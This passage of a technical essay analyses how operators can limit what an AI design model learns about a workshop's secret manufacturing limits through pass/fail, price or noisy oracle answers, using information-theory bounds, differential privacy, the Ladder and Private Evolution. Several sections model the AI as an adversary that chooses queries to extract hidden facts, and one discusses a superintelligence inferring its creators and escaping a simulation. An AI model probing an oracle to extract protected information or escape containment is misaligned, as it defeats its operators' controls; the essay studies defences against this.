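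This rule also prevents the model from adapting. The model submits another design only if every earlier one has failed, so it could have written the whole list before the session began. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) makes the same count for passwords. Someone who tries k passwords can end in only k + 1 states of knowledge, because every wrong guess gets the same reply, whereas a binary search with k comparisons can end in 2ᵏ.

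A model's choice of queries still determines what its 10 bits reveal. If it submits an otherwise manufacturable part with a wall thickness of 0.005 mm, then 0.010 mm, and so on, the part first passes at 0.8 mm, on the 160th query. This locates the workshop's minimum wall thickness to within 0.005 mm, as a binary search would, but leaves no queries for the other thirty-nine limits.

The 10-bit limit depends on three conditions, one of which is that every "fail" looks the same. If failures could arrive after any of ten distinguishable delays, 1,000 queries could leak about 3,300 bits even with the stopping rule. If the oracle named which of forty limits a design broke, the same queries could leak about 5,300 bits.

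The model must also carry no information from one session to the next. Otherwise, if it starts a new session for each task, it can gain up to 10 bits each time, or nearly 1,000 bits over a hundred tasks.

The last condition is that the model must stop once a part passes, so it can't use the oracle to trim that part further. Operators may find this too restrictive. If they let the model continue until the tenth pass, 1,000 queries can leak about 78 bits, compared with about 10 if it stops at the first pass and 1,000 if passes are unlimited.

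### Freezing the rule set

Limits based on the number of queries keep rising as the model asks more. A different kind of limit applies if the oracle never consults the workshop during the project. Operators write down a rule set at the start, and every answer depends only on the submitted design and that rule set. The model can then learn about the workshop only through the rule set. With F for the frozen rule set,

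I(R;T) ≤ I(F;T) ≤ H(F).

By the data processing inequality, the oracle cannot add information about the workshop by processing the rule set.

Suppose the rule set contains forty limits, each with 256 possible settings. Each limit takes at most 8 bits to specify, so the whole set takes at most 320 bits, or 40 bytes. A model that submits a million designs still can't learn more than 320 bits about the rules.

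| Pass/fail queries | No other restriction | Session ends at first pass | Frozen rule set of 320 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 bits | 3.5 bits | 10 bits |
| 100 | 100 bits | 6.7 bits | 100 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10 bits | 320 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 20 bits | 320 bits |

Operators can combine these restrictions, and the lowest limit applies. For example, suppose a model remembers a hundred sessions of up to 1,000 queries, and each session ends at the first pass. The session count alone would limit the leakage to nearly 1,000 bits, but a frozen rule set would lower that limit to 320 bits.

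The true figure is often lower because limits that come from the same tool vary together. If the workshop owns one of eight possible dies, and that die determines ten of the forty limits, those ten contain 3 bits of information in total instead of 80, and all forty contain 243.

Boreale and Pampaloni give a more exact version of this limit. They treat two secrets as indistinguishable if every possible query has the same answer under both. If there are K distinguishable secrets, no number of queries can reveal more than log₂ K bits. For example, if the oracle accepts only designs with dimensions in steps of 0.1 mm, no query can reveal whether the minimum wall thickness is 0.81 or 0.84 mm, because a 0.8 mm wall fails and a 0.9 mm wall passes in both cases. Operators could also round every limit to one of 16 values, which would halve the total to 160 bits but make the oracle reject some parts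 that the workshop could build.

The limit no longer holds if an answer depends on anything outside the frozen rules, such as when a human reviewer remembers that the narrow die is away for repair or a program looks up today's stock. Even when the limit holds, it can be too high to help. If operators used a neural network trained on a workshop's job records, as Balu and colleagues suggested, the rule set would be the network's weights. A million weights of 8 bits each would give a limit of 8 million bits.

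Workshops buy tools and change suppliers, so operators will eventually have to update the rules, and each update can leak more. If an update changes five of the forty limits, there are 658,008 possible sets of five, so revealing which ones changed leaks up to about 19 bits. The new values can leak up to 40 more. A year of monthly updates of this size would raise the upper limit on leakage from 320 bits to about 1,030. The timing of an update can also reveal something, such as when the workshop bought a new press, unless the operators follow a fixed schedule.

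### Public and invented rule sets

Operators can also use a rule set that contains no secrets, since some chip factories have published theirs. One example is SKY130, the process design kit for SkyWater's 130-nanometer process. A process design kit is the package of rules and models that designers need for a particular manufacturing process. According to Cadence, which makes chip design software, SKY130 was the first open-source kit supported by a chip factory. An oracle that applied its rules would reveal nothing that SkyWater keeps secret.

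An oracle that uses SkyWater's public rules would still give the design model information about a real factory, though it wouldn't expose the factory's secrets. If the model has never seen the rules, each answer can reduce its uncertainty about them, which counts as leakage even though anyone else can look them up.

An invented rule set can protect both. In *ASAP7*, Clark, Vashishtha and colleagues describe a realistic design kit for 7-nanometer chips that is "not tied to any specific foundry", or chip factory. They developed it with the chip designer ARM so universities could teach and study advanced chip design. In *ASAP7 Predictive Design Kit Development and Cell Design Technology Co-optimization*, Vashishtha, Vangala and Clark (2017) note that 7-nanometer chips were not yet shipping when they built the kit. Their sample rules for one layer of wiring require wires to be at least 24 nanometers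 wide, forbid bends, and exclude any width that is an even multiple of the minimum. A design model could discover all these rules without learning any factory's actual limits.

A model that worked out the ASAP7 rules would still have a fairly good idea of what 7-nanometer factories can do in general. Vashishtha and colleagues based their assumptions about transistors on industry trends, and the 36-nanometer wire spacing they chose for the lower layers matched what a foundry later demonstrated.

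The drawback is that nobody can build the resulting designs. VLSIDA's *ASU/ARM ASAP7 Predictive 7 nm FinFET PDK* states that no foundry has approved the rules and that designers can't send an ASAP7 design for manufacture. Operators could still use an invented workshop to train a model to work within limits, or to produce rough designs for engineers to adapt to a real workshop. If they drew the invented limits at random from the trade's normal range, without looking at the real workshop, the answers would reveal nothing specific to that workshop, but a "pass" would be weaker evidence that the workshop could make the part.

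### How many queries a secret can withstand

Operators may want to know how many queries a model needs before it can identify a rule set. Kaneko and Baldwin derive a formula for this from Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates uncertainty to errors. They were studying attacks on language models, such as attempts to extract hidden instructions, but the mathematics applies to any secret. If a secret has K equally likely values and each query reveals at most I bits on average, then identifying it with an error rate of at most ε takes at least

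N ≥ ((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. For the frozen rule set, log₂ K is 320. With pass/fail answers worth a full bit each and an allowed error rate of 10%, the model needs at least 0.9 × 320 − 1 = 287 queries. If only one design in 68 passes, so that each answer is worth about 0.11 bits, it needs about 2,600.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I, which operators should not rely on. Suppose the secret is a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the workshop owns a narrow die, and one query reveals it. The answer carries 1 bit, so for an error rate of 1 in 1,024 the formula gives a minimum of ten queries, but the model needs only one and makes no errors. The formula is valid when the secret has enough possible values, but it can then be very weak. For the 320-bit rule set and a 10% error rate, it gives a minimum of only four queries instead of 287.

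Even the better formula gives only the minimum number of queries needed to identify the whole rule set. If that minimum is 287, an operator might set a budget of 280. But 280 one-bit answers are enough to find thirty-five of the forty limits exactly, at 8 bits each, so the model could still learn most of the rule set.

### The chance of a correct guess

Smith argues that the average number of bits leaked can badly misrepresent the risk that someone will guess a secret. Suppose a program holds a random 64-bit number and prints the whole number if its last three bits are all zero, and 1 otherwise. It leaks about 8.2 bits on average, yet an observer learns the entire secret one time in eight. A second program that always prints the last 9 bits leaks more on average, but the observer's chance of guessing the whole number is only 1 in 2⁵⁵.

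A manufacturability oracle could have the same problem. If a bug made it print the entire 320-bit rule set in one session out of eight and nothing in the others, the average leakage would be 40 bits per session. Forty informative pass/fail answers in every session would leak the same average amount, but no session would reveal more than five complete limits.

Smith therefore proposes measuring a secret's vulnerability, which is the probability that an observer's best single guess is correct. Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the observations increase that probability:

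min-entropy leakage = log₂(V after / V before),

where V is the vulnerability and "after" means the average over all possible transcripts. For the first program, this measure gives about 61 bits, and for the second it gives 9, so it ranks them in the order that matters for guessing.

Counting transcripts also limits this measure. Before any queries, no guess is correct with probability greater than V. For any one transcript, the probability that it occurs and the model's guess is then correct is also at most V. Summing over N possible transcripts gives at most N · V, so n pass/fail answers can multiply the chance of a correct guess by at most 2ⁿ, even if the oracle randomizes some of its answers.

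The guarantee weakens quickly. If the model's best guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, ten answers can raise that to at most about 0.1%. After twenty answers, the upper limit exceeds 100% and rules nothing out. The guarantee lasts much longer if the session ends at the first pass, because 1,000 queries then multiply the chance by at most 1,001, about the same as ten unrestricted queries.

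How long the guarantee lasts also depends on what the operators want to protect. It remains meaningful for up to 320 answers for the full 320-bit rule set, but for only eight for a single 8-bit limit and one for a yes-or-no fact with even odds. The model chooses its queries, so it can use them all on the fact the operators most want to hide. The operators should therefore apply the formula to each sensitive fact separately, not only to the whole rule set.

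No single measure of leakage covers every threat. Smith compares the program that sometimes prints the whole secret with one that always prints all but the last three bits. Their min-entropy leakage is almost identical, but the second is worse if the observer gets several guesses, since only eight possibilities remain. The first may be worse if a wrong guess triggers an alarm, because the observer knows when it has the whole secret and can avoid guessing otherwise.

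### What a bit is worth

Suppose a design model has a directory that lists what each of 64 workshops can make, and one of those workshops is behind the oracle. The model submits a part that half of them could make, so either answer eliminates 32 workshops. If it can keep finding parts that split the remaining workshops evenly, it identifies the right one in six answers. It can then look up everything else in the directory about that workshop, perhaps including its address, owner and suppliers.

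A model without the directory could submit the same six parts and get the same six answers. It would learn, for example, that some workshop can make a 0.8 mm wall but not a 1 mm bend radius, without learning the workshop's name. The leakage is at most 6 bits for both models, although the model with the directory can do far more with them.

Boreale and Pampaloni describe a similar attack on medical records. An attacker has a hospital table of ten unnamed patients that lists each one's ZIP code, age, discharge date and disease. The attacker can ask a source for two of the non-medical facts about one patient, John Doe. Asking for his ZIP code and then his age would identify his row in six of the ten possible cases and leave two candidate rows in the other four. The source never mentions a disease, but the attacker can read it from the table. Asking for the discharge date wouldn't separate the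 remaining pairs, because the two rows in each pair match on all three facts. Similarly, an attacker couldn't tell apart workshops with identical capabilities.

The stopping rule would considerably slow the model that has the directory. With only n + 1 possible transcripts after n queries, the model could need 63 queries to be sure of identifying one workshop out of 64, though it might identify it sooner by chance.

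A transcript can also become more useful after the session. If the ignorant model's six answers are saved, a later model that has the directory can use them to identify the workshop. Operators who rely on a model's ignorance therefore have to delete its transcripts, or keep them from better-informed models, even if the answers looked harmless.

### How much a very capable model could infer

A sufficiently capable model might not need a directory, because it could work out much of the missing background itself. The best-known case for this worry is *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a story in which stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. A civilization of unusually intelligent humans receives a grid of about 4.2 million bits and has ten years to study it before the next one arrives. Over several grids, the humans infer the physics of the world that sent the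 message. They eventually discover that they are living in a simulation, learn their creators' psychology and escape. Yudkowsky also suggests that a superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

Yudkowsky accepts that information theory sets limits. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A bounded quantity can still be very large, though people tend to assume otherwise. Yudkowsky gives the example of a supernova, whose power output is also bounded.

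The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, argued in 2023 that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. Two 100-gram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons. No webcam could detect the attraction. The video would also fit many simpler theories, such as a constant downward force or a camera on an accelerating spaceship. Extra frames soon stop helping, because the 2,001st shows almost nothing new. On this view, a deduction requires suitable observations, usually from an experiment that isolates one variable, and intelligence can't replace them.

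Attempts to decode puzzle messages give some support to each side. *Challenge*, a forum post inspired by the same theme, asks readers to find the short program that generated a file. Readers had quickly solved an earlier puzzle in which each number was a simple function of two earlier ones. Its author expected nobody to solve the new puzzle, and thought this would show how hard it is for people to infer even fairly simple programs. The European Space Agency reports that a father and daughter decoded a simulated alien message in 2024 after running simulations for days. The message was a simple image of five amino acids, which someone who knew no chemistry would probably not have recognized. All of these solvers were people, so their failures would be weak evidence about what a much more capable AI system could do.

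Unlike titotal's webcam, a design model can run experiments. When it changes only a bracket's bend radius and resubmits the part, it isolates a variable, which titotal says a deduction requires. It should therefore be able to learn any simple limit that affects the verdict. But it receives much less data than Yudkowsky's humans. The frozen rule set of 320 bits is equivalent to a little over five minutes of flickering stars, and a session of 1,000 queries that ends at the first pass is equivalent to ten seconds.

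These totals are so small that a model couldn't plausibly reconstruct an economy from the oracle's answers alone, but a few bits can be enough to choose between possibilities it has already worked out. Thirty-three bits are enough to single out one person among everyone alive. If a rule set's limits fall on round numbers of inches, for example, a model that knows where people use inches can guess the workshop's country from a few answers. Operators can't predict every such inference, so they would do better to keep their most sensitive facts from influencing the rule set at all. Yudkowsky and titotal would agree that a model can't deduce a supplier's name from answers that would be the same for any supplier.

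## Noisy and thresholded answers

An oracle can stay useful over many queries and reveal less if some of its answers are wrong, or if it gives new information only occasionally. Suppose it works out the true verdict on each part and then flips it with probability 1/4. If a pass and a fail were equally likely beforehand, the answer carries

1 − H(1/4) ≈ 0.19 bits,

where H(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits is the entropy of a coin that lands heads one time in four. The answer carries less if the model could partly predict the verdict, so a hundred of these answers leak at most 19 bits, compared with 100 for truthful ones.

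Random flipping also makes any single answer inconclusive. If a truthful oracle rejects a 0.7 mm wall on an otherwise sound part, the workshop's minimum must be higher. A "fail" from the noisy oracle only triples the odds that the minimum is higher.

Differential privacy is a standard way to state this kind of protection. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call two datasets adjacent if they differ in one record. A randomized program A is ε-differentially private if, for all adjacent datasets S and S′ and every set of outputs O,

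Pr[A(S) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ O].

When ε is small, the output is about equally likely under either dataset. A weaker version adds a small probability δ to the right-hand side. If the dataset is a single record holding a workshop's whole rule set, any two possible rule sets are adjacent. When answers are flipped with probability 0.25, a given answer is at most 0.75/0.25 = 3 times as likely under one rule set as under another, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

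The values of ε add up over queries, even if the model chooses each query based on earlier answers. Ten flipped answers have a total ε of about 11. Dwork and colleagues convert ε into bits. No output can raise the probability of any dataset of n records by more than a factor of e^(εn), which is 1.44 · εn bits. For one workshop and one flipped answer, that is a factor of 3, or 1.6 bits. This bound is higher than 0.19 bits because it covers the worst case instead of the average.

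When each answer has a small ε, the total ε grows more slowly than the sum of the individual values. *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (2020) describes it as growing roughly with the square root of the number of queries. By Dwork and colleagues' formula, 1,000 answers with ε = 0.1 each have a total ε of about 27 instead of 100, if the operators accept a δ of one in a million. But a verdict with ε = 0.1 is wrong 47.5% of the time.

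Flipping even a quarter of the oracle's answers can make a "pass" nearly worthless. If only one design in 68 meets the workshop's limits, about 96% of the passes will then be false.

### Repeated and near-identical queries

If the oracle draws fresh noise each time, the model can submit the same part repeatedly and take the majority answer. The majority is right 84% of the time after three submissions, 97% after eleven and 99.4% after 21. With 21 submissions per step, the binary search for the 0.8 mm wall limit takes 210 queries instead of ten and succeeds about 94% of the time.

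The oracle should therefore store its answer to each design and return the same answer whenever any copy of the model submits that design again, although this makes a wrong answer permanent.

Storing answers does not stop a model from testing the same feature repeatedly with irrelevant changes to the part. It can submit 21 brackets with the same wall thickness, moving a hole by a hundredth of a millimeter each time. Operators could round every dimension to the nearest half millimeter before looking up the answer, but the model could then move the hole by half a millimeter or change another dimension.

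Adding noise to the rule set once, before the first query, is safer. If the real minimum wall is 0.8 mm, the operators might draw a noisy limit of 0.87 mm and have the oracle apply it consistently. The model can find 0.87 mm by binary search, but differential privacy still holds after any further processing of a private result, so a million queries reveal no more about the real limit than the noisy limit itself does.

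### What the guarantee protects

The amount of noise depends on which differences the operators want to hide. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential curve, with a scale of Δ/ε, which is also the average size of the noise. The sensitivity, Δ, is the most that changing one record can alter the true value. If the wall limit could be anywhere from 0 to 5 mm, Δ is 5 mm, and at ε = 1 the average size of the noise would be 5 mm, as large as the limit's whole range.

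Blowfish privacy is a looser standard that lets a data owner specify which values must be hard to tell apart. Hu, Babu and Milani (2026), in *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis*, give the example of protecting the difference between ages 34 and 35 but not between 34 and 70. A workshop could protect only the differences between limits within 0.1 mm of each other, which would reduce the noise to a scale of 0.1 mm at ε = 1. Limits of 0.8 and 1.2 mm are four 0.1 mm steps apart, so the guarantee between them weakens to ε = 4. The guarantee also weakens if one tool determines several limits, because replacing the tool changes them all at once.

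This saving disappears if the operators add noise to the verdicts instead of the limits. Moving the limit from 0.8 to 0.9 mm flips the verdict on a 0.85 mm wall, so the verdict needs as much noise as if the limit had moved by several millimeters. Hu and colleagues found the same problem in a system where each private record votes for the nearest candidate. They replaced the all-or-nothing vote with one that shifts gradually, which reduced errors under strict privacy settings but increased them once ε rose above a crossover point of about 0.16 to 0.46 in their tests.

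Operators also have to decide what counts as a record. Suppose a region has 300 suppliers that can make a total of 150,000 brackets a month, and none can make more than 1,000. An oracle that reports the total with ε = 1 must add noise with a scale of 1,000 brackets. This hides whether any one supplier is in the data, but it reveals the region's capacity to within about 0.7% on average. Hiding the total by protecting all 300 suppliers at once would take noise with a scale of 300,000 brackets, twice the region's capacity.

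Standard differential privacy therefore protects a supplier but not the region. *Protecting Global Properties of Datasets with Distribution Privacy Mechanisms* (2022) notes that extending the guarantee to groups is useful only when the groups are small relative to the dataset. *Summary Statistic Privacy in Data Sharing* (2023) gives the example of a cloud provider whose mix of server types is a business secret. The mix is a property of the whole dataset and cannot be inferred from any single record.

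Other definitions let the owner protect such a property directly. *Attribute Privacy* (2020) expresses secrets as functions of all the records and proposes adding Gaussian noise to hide some of those secrets. Pufferfish, a more general framework, requires the owner to state each secret and, as *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) explains, what an attacker might already believe. Stating those beliefs is difficult when the attacker is a design model whose knowledge nobody can fully list. Pufferfish guarantees also don't always add up over repeated queries the way ε does.

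### The sparse vector technique

The sparse vector technique spends its privacy budget, the total ε that the operators allow, mainly on answers above a threshold. Lyu, Su and Li (2016), in *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy*, give a version that works as follows:

1. Draw Laplace noise with scale 2Δ/ε and add it to the threshold once.
2. For each query, draw new noise with scale 4cΔ/ε and add it to the true value.
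3. Return "above" if the noisy value reaches the noisy threshold, and "below" otherwise.
4. Stop after c answers of "above".

The whole session is ε-differentially private, however many "below" answers it includes. Changing one record can raise each query's value by at most Δ, and raising the threshold by Δ would offset all of these increases at once, so a single draw of threshold noise protects every "below" answer. Protecting an "above" answer this way would require lowering the threshold instead, so the protection has to come from the noise added to that answer's own query, and this noise must grow with c.

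A manufacturability oracle could count how many of the 300 workshops in a network can make a part and return a "pass" if the count is at least 100. Removing one workshop changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1. The table gives the chance of a "pass" at ε = 1.

| Workshops that can make the part | Session ends at first pass (c = 1) | Session ends at tenth pass (c = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.001% | 4% |
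| 80 | 0.4% | 30% |
| 120 | 99.6% | 70% |
| 220 | over 99.999% | 97.5% |

Ending the session at the first pass makes the noisy verdicts much more reliable, and it limits leakage even when no noise is added. With c = 10, a hundred designs that no workshop could make would produce about four false passes, and each would use up a tenth of the allowance. For a cost oracle, "above" could mean that enough workshops would make the part within budget.

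The technique is easy to get wrong. Four of the six versions that Lyu and colleagues examined did not provide the claimed privacy. The mistakes included releasing the noisy value itself, adding no noise to the queries and setting no limit on "above" answers. In one version, the noise did not grow with c. Its designers used c from 50 to 400, which made the true ε about 75 to 600 times the stated one. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) reports a computer-checked proof for a version in which the queries don't depend on earlier answers, but a design model's queries usually do.

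### The Ladder

Machine learning contests that give every submission a precise score are open to attacks like Whitehill's. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose releasing a new score only when a contestant makes real progress:

1. Set a step size, η, and record the contestant's best score so far. Lower scores are better.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test data.
3. If the score beats the best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and report it as the new best.
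4. Otherwise, repeat the old best.

The Ladder uses no noise. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible transcripts. If scores run from 0 to 1, the transcript after t submissions takes at most

(1/η + 2) · log₂(4t/η) bits

to describe. With n test cases and k submissions, a suitable η keeps the error in the best reported score to the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

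Blum and Hardt demonstrated the difference with an attack that submits random answers, keeps those that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote. The combined answers are no better than guesses on new data, but with 4,000 hidden labels, the method used by the contest site Kaggle gave them a strongly inflated score. A version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only the small bias expected from chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle.

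A cost oracle could use the Ladder with prices up to $200 and a step of $10. If the model submitted the four parts whose exact quotes revealed the workshop's price formula, the Ladder would round the first price to $80 and repeat $80 for the others, because none of them is cheaper. For 1,000 queries, Blum and Hardt's formula limits the leakage to 358 bits, and directly counting the possible sequences of falling prices lowers the limit to 139 bits. In comparison, 1,000 exact quotes in cents could leak up to about 14,300 bits.

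The Ladder works here only if every submitted design does the same job. Otherwise, a model could submit a tiny cube and set a best price that no useful bracket could beat. Operators therefore have to check each design against the customer's requirements before pricing it. The Ladder also gives the model no information about how much worse a failed attempt was.

Contestants can weaken the protection by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of a design model should therefore share one ladder.

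### The reusable holdout

Researchers often develop a model on one dataset, the training set, and check it on another, the holdout set. Repeated checks gradually fit the model to the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, a program called Thresholdout, limits this by correcting the researcher only when the two datasets disagree:

1. The researcher asks for an average between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy.
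2. Thresholdout calculates it on both datasets and compares the difference with a noisy threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, Thresholdout returns the training-set figure, which the researcher could have calculated anyway.
4. Otherwise, it returns the holdout figure with added noise and deducts one from a budget of B corrections.

If the holdout set has n independent records, the number of questions answered accurately can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of corrections grows more slowly than n². In one experiment, Dwork and colleagues gave each of 20,000 records 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be more than 50% accurate on new data. On a standard holdout set of half the records, a classifier that used 500 selected attributes appeared to be over 63% accurate. Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. When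 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the researchers could still find a good classifier.

A cost oracle could use a public price formula in place of the training set. The model would estimate each part's price from the formula, and the oracle would confirm any estimate within about 10% of the workshop's real price. If the error was larger, the oracle would return a noisy version of the real price. Most of the leakage would come from parts that the workshop prices differently from the rest of the trade.

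SparseValidate, another method from Dwork and colleagues, suits pass/fail answers better. It answers yes-or-no questions without noise until it reaches a limit on total questions or on "yes" answers. A design model could submit its own prediction with each part and ask whether the prediction is wrong. With a limit of 1,000 parts and ten corrections, the transcript leaks at most about 78 bits. The same bound applies to a session that ends at the tenth pass, but here a model that predicts well could get hundreds of passes. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a method for confirming scientific hypotheses that also returns only yes-or-no answers.

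### Private Evolution

Private Evolution is the closest working system to a design model that learns from a noisy oracle. It produces artificial data that resembles a private dataset without showing the private data to the generator. The method, described in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023), starts with random images from an existing model. A separate program gives each private image one vote, which goes to the most similar generated image. It then adds noise to the vote counts, discards low counts and selects images according to the remaining votes. The generator makes variations of the selected images, and the process repeats.

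*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) notes that the company running the generator does not need to be trusted, because it never receives the private data. The same would be true of a design model that proposed parts and received only noisy votes from workshops.

Lin and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images (lower is better). On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs of everyday things, they reached an FID below 7.9 with ε = 0.67, while the best earlier method needed ε = 32. Their generator was trained on ImageNet, a similar collection of photographs.

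Private Evolution performed worse when the private images were unlike anything in the generator's training data. For medical images of lymph nodes, a classifier trained on the artificial data was 80% accurate at ε = 10, compared with 91% for a method that trained the generator on the private images. This matters for a design model that was not trained on manufacturing data, because the votes can only select from the designs the model generates.

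Later versions of Private Evolution work with other generators. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 3* (2025) uses simulators instead of large AI models, and a CAD program could play a similar role. The paper also reports that Microsoft and Apple have adopted Private Evolution. For tables of data, Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4*, change entries at random and use the votes to choose among the results. Their method improved classification accuracy by up to 10% over the best earlier method and ran 28 times faster. At ε = 1, earlier methods quickly failed on tables in which the label depended on all the features together, a pattern that resembles manufacturing rules about combinations of features.

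*Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (McMillan, Talwar and Zhou, 2026) proves that standard versions of Private Evolution can still miss a constant fraction of the clusters in a dataset, even when the clusters are far apart. The paper's own version finds every cluster under certain assumptions, but each cluster must contain enough records, and that minimum grows roughly as √(n/ε). If each record were a workshop, a few workshops with unusual abilities might have no influence on the designs.

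The guarantee covers the worst case, and ordinary candidates reveal much less. In *Canaries in the Bank*, Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026) tried to detect whether a particular person's data was among the votes in a system with a theoretical ε of 1.695. With the usual candidates, they could demonstrate an ε of only about 0.25. The figure rose to 1.11 when they invented people whose records were random strings and replaced fewer than 1% of the candidates with matching ones. A design model that chose its queries to expose an unusual workshop could probably also learn much more than one that submitted ordinary parts.

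### One factory instead of thousands of records

These methods need many similar private records. By the formula that McMillan and colleagues use, ten rounds of Private Evolution at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 need noise with a standard deviation of about 22 votes. Votes from a thousand similar records stand out against that noise, but a single factory's one vote does not. *PE-means* (2026), which adapts Private Evolution to find clusters, notes that noise can give false votes to candidates far from the private data. With a single factory, nearly all the apparent votes would be false. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) prove for several voting rules that a private vote can reliably return the true winner only if the margin of victory is large enough.

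The sparse vector technique fails in the same way. Suppose the value is 1 for a part the factory can make and 0 for a part it can't, the threshold is 0.5, and the session ends at the first pass. At ε = 1, a buildable part then has a 54% chance of passing on the first query, and an unbuildable part has a 46% chance. With 10,000 records, Thresholdout can make 50 corrections at ε = 1 using noise of scale 0.01. With one record, a single correction at the same ε needs noise of scale 2, which is twice the range of the answer.

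A factory could instead treat its past jobs as the records, since it may have thousands of them. Private Evolution could then generate parts like those the factory usually makes, while hiding whether any one customer's job was in the data. But the generated parts would still reveal what the factory's machines can do, because that information is spread across the whole set of jobs.

The counting bounds for the Ladder and SparseValidate still hold for one factory because they don't depend on the number of records. They limit total leakage but don't hide any particular fact.

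A network of workshops could use differential privacy properly. Each workshop would vote for the proposed bracket that it could make most cheaply, and the design model would receive only the noisy totals. The noise would hide each workshop's vote. The winning bracket would suit the network as a whole, but the workshop that received the order might be unable to make it. The totals would also reveal the network's collective capabilities, the kind of regional fact that standard differential privacy does not protect.

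## What restricted feedback costs in design quality

Operators can prevent leakage entirely by never telling the design model any verdicts. The model produces a batch of designs, and people keep the ones that the workshop can make. This protects the workshop as long as the model learns nothing about their choice, but it wastes most of the designs. Feedback reduces the waste and can improve the final design, but it leaks some information.

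### Filtering without feedback

If each design has an independent probability p of being buildable, a batch of n designs includes at least one buildable design with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, which is about 300 designs if 1% are buildable and about 30,000 if 0.01% are.

The cost of filtering depends on how many designs are needed and what it costs to produce and check each one. Designing the magnesium stent took $19 in model calls. At that price, 300 designs would cost $5,700 and 30,000 would cost $570,000. If a machinist spent ten minutes checking each design, 300 would take 50 hours and 30,000 would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A program that applies the workshop's rules could check either batch cheaply, so filtering suits workshops that have written their rules down.

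Operators can also screen the designs with physics simulations before the machinist sees them. If the simulations reject 99% of the unbuildable designs and none of the buildable ones, a batch of 30,000 shrinks to about 300.

These figures hold only if each design is an independent attempt, but models tend to repeat their mistakes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTDRC*, built a team of language-model agents to repair chip layouts that broke the ASAP7 rules. On violations that an automatic tool had failed to fix, a single run produced a clean layout 30.4% of the time. If every run on every task had that chance, at least one of five runs would succeed 84% of the time. The actual rate was 55.7%, because some tasks were much harder than others and extra runs helped less with those.

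Filtering fails completely when every design has the same fault. For example, if the workshop can't get tungsten, it can't build any of 30,000 designs that all include a tungsten counterweight. Asking for designs in varied materials and shapes reduces this risk.

### Why a good design reveals a limit

A design that is nearly as good as the workshop allows has to contain information about the workshop's limits. For example, the lightest flat plate the workshop can make is the thinnest one. Suppose the model starts with a range of 0 to 5 mm for the minimum thickness, and the true value is 1 mm. If the model can reliably get within 1% of the lowest possible weight, its plate will be between 1 and 1.01 mm thick, which locates the limit to within about 0.01 mm. The range contains 500 intervals of that size, so the plate contains log₂ 500, or about 9, bits of information about the limit.

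Changing the form of the answers can't avoid this, because verdicts, prices and noisy scores all have to convey about 9 bits before the model can design that plate. Accepting a heavier plate reduces the leakage, as the table shows. Its last column gives the number of evenly spaced thicknesses the model would have to offer if it received no feedback and the workshop chose the plate.

| Extra weight accepted | Information about the limit | Plates needed without feedback |
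|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 bits | 10 |
| 10% | 5.6 bits | 50 |
| 1% | 9.0 bits | 500 |
| 0.1% | 12.3 bits | 5,000 |

The first few bits save most of the weight. Reducing the excess from 50% to 10% takes 2.3 bits, while reducing it from 1% to 0.1% takes 3.3 bits and saves less than 1% of the plate's weight.

Published guidelines can replace some of this information. If a trade guide gives 1.5 mm as a safe thickness for any workshop, the model can use that value without a query, though the plate will weigh 50% more than necessary. The guide also narrows the range to 0–1.5 mm, so getting within 1% would take about 7.2 bits from the workshop instead of 9.

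Filtering requires many more designs when there are several limits. For two independent limits like this one, the model would need to produce 250,000 combinations, while 18 bits of feedback would be enough to find the right one. Each extra limit multiplies the number of designs by 500 but adds only 9 bits of feedback.

Operators can sometimes avoid both problems by having the model design everything except the thickness. A program at the workshop then fills in the smallest thickness the workshop can make. Anyone who sees the finished plate can still learn the limit, but the model never sees the plate. This works less well if the limit affects the rest of the design. A bracket with 3 mm walls may need no stiffening ribs, while one with 1 mm walls may need several, so the model would have to prepare a version for each case.

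### Pass/fail answers compared with full reports

Most experiments on feedback for design agents compare detailed reports with no reports and leave out pass/fail answers. An exception is *Can It Actually Work?* (2026), in which Zhang, Huang and colleagues asked language models to design 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, winches and alarm clocks, and simulated whether the mechanisms worked. In the full version, a second agent adapted a fixed set of tests to each design. The designer then received a report of the failed requirements, the measurements and any parts that overlapped.

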